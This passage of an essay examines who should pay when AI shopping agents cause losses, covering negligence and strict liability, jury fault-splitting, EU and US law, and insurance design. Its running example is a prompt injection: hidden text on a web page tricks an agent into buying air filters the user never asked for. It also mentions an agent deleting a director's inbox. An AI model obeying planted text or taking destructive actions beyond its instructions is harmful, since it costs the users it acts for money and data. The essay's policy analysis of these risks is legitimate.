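| Who pays for losses | Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Users | $60,000 | $500,000 | $560,000 |
| Deployer, always | Deployer | $70,000 | $500,000 | $570,000 |
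| Developer, always | Developer | $100,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Each pays a third | Users and deployer | $130,000 | $250,000 | $380,000 |
| Deployer, unless the user was careless | Users and deployer | $130,000 | $250,000 | $380,000 |
| Whichever company was careless; otherwise users | All three | $230,000 | $125,000 | $355,000 |

The last row shows a negligence rule. If the deployer skipped screening while the others took care, it would owe $250,000, so it spends the $70,000 to screen. The developer takes care for the same reason. Once both companies have taken care, they owe nothing. Users then bear the remaining losses, so they read the screen.

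A deployer that must always pay for losses could also pay the developer to train the agent better, if the deployer is big enough to negotiate. When users and the deployer are already taking care, better training would save the deployer $125,000, so it could pay the developer $100,000 and still gain.

### What a court would need to know

Negligence does best in the table because the table assumes well-informed courts. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) mentions a common but disputed test, under which a company is careless if the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm exceeds the burden of preventing it. By that test, a shopping app would be careless to omit a screening tool that costs 5 cents per order and prevents 10 cents of losses, but not to omit a human checker who costs a dollar per order and prevents at most 20 cents. A court would need those figures, and companies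 rarely publish them.

The harm must also be foreseeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that this is likely to make claims against developers hard to prove, because agents may cause harm in ways that are difficult to predict. That argument is much weaker for prompt injection, since developers publish how often such attacks succeed against their own models.

Common practice might protect a careless company too. Under the English *Bolam* case, a professional isn't negligent if a responsible body of fellow professionals accepts what he did. If most deployers give their agents more access than the agents need, a deployer that does the same might cite that practice in its defense. American courts have been less willing to accept this defense. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, even though the industry hadn't generally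 adopted them.

Even a perfect standard has little effect if few victims file claims. In the example, if only one victim in five files a claim, a deployer that skips screening expects to pay $50,000 instead of $250,000, so skipping screening saves it $20,000.

### What legal scholars propose

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, American law professors, start from the fact that AI agents have no intentions. They conclude, according to Li's article for actuaries, *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, that responsibility belongs to the principal, the person or company for whom the agent acts. They also argue that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care" by using an AI agent instead of a human one. A shop that would be careless to let a new clerk approve refunds of any size would be just as careless to let an AI agent do so.

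This rules out blaming the software, but it doesn't identify the principal. The shopping agent acts for the man, runs on the deployer's service, and uses the developer's model.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that naively applying ordinary agency law could encourage companies to supervise their agents less, because a principal's liability depends partly on how much control it has over its agent. Kolt prefers to build on another part of agency law, which holds a principal liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent. Under such a rule, a shop would risk liability if it let a model issue refunds despite the model's poor published record against attacks.

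Kolt suggests dividing liability among companies based on each one's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to prevent or remedy it. Considering resources helps victims get paid, and it can also encourage prevention when the richer company is able to prevent or reduce the loss. But if a start-up could have prevented a theft with a spending cap, holding a rich developer liable would give the start-up less reason to set one.

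Other scholars favour strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes David Vladeck's argument that advanced AI fits so poorly with the usual law of principals and agents that strict liability may be the only stable rule. *Acting with AI* itself bases the choice of rule first on how the person and the AI divided the planning. Strict or product liability is suitable when the AI is only a tool, but the developer may be liable when the AI plans independently, as a contractor would.

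*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that strict liability can make cases cheaper, since the victim needn't prove carelessness. It also explains that American "strict" product liability is close to negligence when the claim is about a product's design, because the plaintiff generally has to show that a reasonable alternative existed. A claim about a model that was fooled by planted text would probably be a design claim, because every copy of the model has the same weakness.

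Strict liability for deployers has a practical advantage, because the user already knows which company to ask for a refund. The deployer also holds the agent's log and decides what the agent may spend. Strict liability for developers could protect the customers of thousands of deployers at once, but a deployer that never paid for losses would have no financial reason to cap its agent's spending.

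*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) divides responsibility according to who can best prevent, monitor or control each risk. The last column of the table applies these principles to the air filters.

| Party | Main responsibilities | Would it pay for the filters? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | Actions outside the user's permission, unsafe automation it controls, missing logs | Probably, because the man asked for a dehumidifier |
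| Platform that hosts the account | Careless login or interface security, unjustified blocking of certified agents | Possibly, if its poor security helped the attack |
| Account holder | Malicious agents he knowingly authorises, fraudulent instructions, warnings he knowingly overrides | No, unless he overrode a required warning |
| Independent certifier | Grossly careless or corrupt reviews | Only if its review was that bad |

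This would give the deployer a strong reason to screen web pages, but the table has no row for a separate model developer. Users would not have to pay for losses caused by ordinary inattention, so they would have less reason to read the approval screen. Zhang and Xu suggest these principles but acknowledge that their economic model doesn't prove that any one liability rule is best.

### When juries divide the blame

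A court can also divide a loss by fault. Suppose an agent pays a forged invoice for $60,000, and a jury finds the customer 40% at fault, the deployer 35% and the developer 25%. The customer recovers $36,000, of which the deployer pays $21,000 and the developer pays $15,000.

If the deployer is bankrupt, the customer can collect the full $36,000 from the developer under joint and several liability, but only $15,000 otherwise. Joint and several liability therefore gives a developer a reason to care whether the deployers it sells to can pay, and perhaps to require them to carry insurance.

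Many American states also deny compensation to a victim whose share of the fault is above a set limit. If the limit is 50%, a customer who is 50% at fault for losing $60,000 recovers $30,000, and one who is 51% at fault recovers nothing. A deployer would then gain a great deal by persuading jurors that the customer wrote vague instructions.

Jurors may resist such sharp limits. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors and AI, cites Best and Donohue's finding that juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50% in states with a limit of this kind than in states without one. It also cites work by Hans that found no support for the simple idea that jurors hold companies liable because the companies are wealthy. So a wealthy deployer shouldn't assume that a jury will make it pay for others' mistakes.

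### Objections to stricter liability

Making deployers pay could slow the adoption of agents. In the earlier example, losses from fraud and errors averaged 20 cents an order, so full liability would add at most 20 cents to the deployer's cost per order. If users wouldn't pay an extra 20 cents for the agent, it probably isn't worth running. The objection is stronger when the deployer can't charge for the benefits. Suppose each order saves the user a dollar's worth of time, but the deployer earns only 10 cents and can't raise its price. Full liability would then make it withdraw a useful service.

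Unclear liability can also slow adoption. Busch warns in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, that without clear rules consumers have little reason to trust agents and companies have little incentive to offer them. According to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that worries that rules written for humans will slow agents down, asked the US consumer finance regulator to ensure that people who use approved agents keep their right to have payment errors corrected.

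Stricter rules may also drive out the firms with more reliable products. Kolt considers holding specialised agents to a higher standard than general ones, which seems reasonable because a specialised agent should be better at its job. But companies such as OpenAI and Google might then stop building specialised agents and leave the market to poorer firms with less reliable products. The higher standard would deter judgment-proof firms least, because they can't pay the damages.

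Disputes about what caused a loss are the most serious difficulty when the loss is small. If the man and the deployer each spend $300 arguing over whether a web page hijacked the agent or the agent misread him, they spend $600 on a $400 claim. Under strict liability they wouldn't need to argue about carelessness, but they could still argue about cause. A simple remedy is to make the deployer refund any purchase that doesn't match the recorded request, and then let it seek repayment from the developer or the marketer.

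The deployer could still lose the record, or never make one. *Acting with AI* argues that missing evidence isn't neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logging. A court could presume that the missing log would have helped the user, which would make it cheaper to keep good logs than to lose them.

### The law in December 2026

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame someone else's carelessness. The law removes one defense but creates no new right to compensation. American courts also often reject negligence and product claims over purely financial losses and expect people to rely on their contracts instead, which would hurt the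 man with the filters.

Colorado's new AI law goes further by dividing fault between developers and deployers, but only in certain discrimination lawsuits over decisions such as lending. Chargeflow says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and doesn't target shopping agents.

Federal regulators have added little. According to Chargeflow, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that this wasn't the time for new laws on AI agents.

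The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects, even if nobody proves they were careless. Courts can consider a product's cybersecurity when deciding whether it was defective. They can also order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses, which partly addresses the problem of missing logs.

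The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. If a hijacked agent deleted a family's photographs, the family might have a claim. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the man who paid $400 for undamaged air filters wouldn't have a claim under it, though national contract law might help him. The directive therefore gives developers more reason to prevent agents from deleting files than from buying the wrong thing.

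The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and that the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. According to Chargeflow, Article 26 covers agents that make contracts for consumers. At first use, consumers would choose whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria such as a price limit, or none. They would keep their consumer rights even if they chose full autonomy.

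The agent's provider would also need the consumer's confirmation whenever somebody paid it to propose a contract or it had a conflict of interest with the merchant. This might not have stopped the air filter sale, because the commission went to the marketer, not to the company behind the app.

The proposal would also ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, but hidden text deceives the consumer's agent, and the consumer never sees it. Busch observed in July, before the proposal appeared, that EU law protects people from manipulative design but gives their agents no equivalent protection. The proposed ban also covers practices that otherwise distort consumers' economic behaviour, so a court might apply it to hidden text.

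The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases. A fine can raise investment even if no victim files a claim, but it would depend on breaches of the rules, not on users' financial losses. A company could offer all three confirmation settings and still run an agent that is easy to trick. Article 26 also leaves the validity of contracts to national law and excludes financial services.

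Britain may change its rules too. The Treasury consulted until 6 October on whether payment law on consent, checks and liability needs to change for AI agents. Chargeflow had found no Treasury response by mid-November.

### How insurance can help or hurt

A liable deployer may buy insurance, which can undo the incentive that liability creates to invest in robustness, because the insurer pays for the losses. Insurance can preserve that incentive if the premium depends on how well the deployer protects its agent.

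Suppose the shopping app bears all of its agent's losses, which start at $1 million a year and fall with spending along the same curve as before. The table shows how different policies change its best choice. A flat-premium policy has a price that doesn't depend on the firm's protection.

| Insurance | Yearly spending on protection | Remaining losses |
|---|---|---|
| None | $216,000 | $316,000 |
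| Full cover, premium falls by the full reduction in expected losses | $216,000 | $316,000 |
| Full cover, premium falls by half of that reduction | $124,000 | $447,000 |
| 80% cover, flat premium | $41,000 | $707,000 |
| Full cover, flat premium | $0 | $1,000,000 |

An insurer that can't measure protection well can make the firm bear part of each loss, as in the 80% policy. It can also refuse to insure a firm that fails a test. For an agent, the test could be a fixed number of attacks by hired testers and a check of its spending caps. The firm would have to repeat the test after changing models, since the old result would be weak evidence of the new model's robustness.

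Insurers might also correct deployers' bad forecasts. A deployer that has gone five years without an incident may think its agent is safe, while an insurer with thousands of customers has probably seen what happens when an attack succeeds. An insurer may also pay for research that no deployer would fund alone. In the earlier example of 1,000 deployers with a shared flaw, a yearly search for the flaw would cost $200,000 and save each deployer $500. An insurer that covered 500 of them would save $250,000 in claims, so it would gain by paying for the search itself.

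But a shared flaw is expensive to insure. If all 1,000 deployers can lose $100,000 in the same week, an insurer that covers them all needs access to $100 million, even though the losses average $1 million a year. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer must collect another $5 million a year. Each deployer would then pay about $6,000 a year to cover an average loss of $1,000. Insurers can lower this cost by sharing the risk with other insurers, but a planted sentence will always be harder to insure against than separate thefts.

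### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, thinks the law is fairly clear about who is liable for an agent's actions, but that the risk is hard to price because agents leave sparse records and don't always behave the same way twice. In Li's example, an agent deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory, and it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why.

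Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to add to general liability policies. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and a category that includes libel and some invasions of privacy.

General liability policies don't usually cover purely financial losses even without these exclusions, so a deployer that wants cover for a shopping agent's misdirected purchases needs professional liability, crime or cyber insurance. Li expects agents to cause claims under several kinds of policy. An agent that leaks its passwords could cause a cyber claim, and one that sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person could cause a professional liability claim. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader AI exclusion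 that applies to professional liability policies.

An insurance exclusion can raise investment. A rich deployer that loses flat-premium cover must pay for its own failures again, so it has more reason to prevent them. A deployer with few assets gains little reason to guard against large risks, and its victims lose the insurer that would have paid them.

Specialist AI insurance has been on sale since at least 2025. Armilla, a Canadian company working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy for legal claims over AI tools that perform worse than expected. This suits a chatbot that becomes less accurate over time, but it may suit prompt injection less well, since an agent that was easy to trick on the first day hasn't become worse. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sells cover for agents alongside a security standard, AIUC-1, that requires regular testing. This is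 closer to the policies in the table that preserve incentives, though there is no good public evidence yet that its customers lose less.

### Evidence from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance has existed for much longer, and its record is mixed. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 200 policies that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Many used flat rates. Others adjusted the price for a firm's revenue or industry, and only the more sophisticated ones also considered its security measures. A firm with one of the simpler policies could improve its security without paying any less.

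After ransomware claims surged around 2020, insurers raised prices, and many began to demand multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. This suggests that insurers can push firms to adopt a known safeguard, but may wait for heavy losses before doing so.

Agents are harder to assess, because an insurer can ask a firm whether it uses multi-factor authentication but has to attack an agent to learn how easily it is tricked. The insurer could start with simpler facts, such as which model the agent runs on, how much it may spend without approval and whether it can reach private data. Even the model would be harder to establish if the developer routes some requests to an older one.

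### When to make insurance compulsory

A large deployer can pay for ordinary fraud, such as a few thousand $400 purchases, so making it insure against those losses would mostly add paperwork. Compulsory insurance makes more sense for a firm that could cause much more harm than it can pay for, such as the earlier start-up with $10 million in assets and an agent that could cause $100 million of harm.

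If that start-up had to buy full cover, and the premium fell as its actual risk fell, it would do best to spend $216,000 on protection and pay a premium of about $316,000. It would then bear the full expected cost of its agent. If the agent earned only $300,000 a year, the start-up wouldn't launch it, which is the right result. But with a flat premium it would have no reason to spend anything on protection, so the law would compensate victims without reducing their number.

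Minimum capital requirements instead make the firm keep enough of its own money at stake. They don't require anyone to measure how robust an agent is, so they may work better when insurers can't measure that. Shavell points out in his 2005 paper on the two remedies that capital requirements have a drawback: they exclude some firms that ought to operate.

Suppose a company with $60 million in assets runs the same agent. Its assets would cover 60% of the possible harm, so it spends $145,000 on protection. Protection and expected harm together cost $553,000 a year, which is $21,000 more than the lowest achievable total. If the agent earned $2 million a year, a rule requiring $100 million in assets would exclude the company and waste far more than it saved. Compulsory insurance would let the company keep running the agent and, if the premium were set well, would also eliminate the $21,000 of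 waste.

Zhang and Xu suggest a narrower requirement: providers of high-risk agents may have to buy insurance or post a bond before an independent body certifies them. Platforms then couldn't refuse a certified agent just because it was automated, but they could still block an uncertified one. A deployer would have a reason to pass the tests even if no victim sued, because it could lose access to customers' accounts if it failed. In their simulations, certification did better than both full platform control and an unrestricted right to use agents in 13 of 14 versions of the model. They chose the inputs to illustrate their argument, so this isn't evidence of how much a real scheme would help.

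Compulsory liability insurance pays only for harm for which the insured firm is legally liable. If a deployer's terms validly make the user bear a $400 loss, the deployer's insurer owes the user nothing. Lawmakers would therefore need to decide who is liable before requiring insurance.

The insurer must also be able to pay. After an attack on a widely used model, insurers could run short of money at the same time as deployers. A partial solution exists in American nuclear law, which requires the owners of all the country's reactors to contribute after an accident too large for one plant's insurance. A similar pool for agents would give each deployer a reason to care about flaws in its rivals' agents. It would also need to charge careless members more, or careful members would pay for them.
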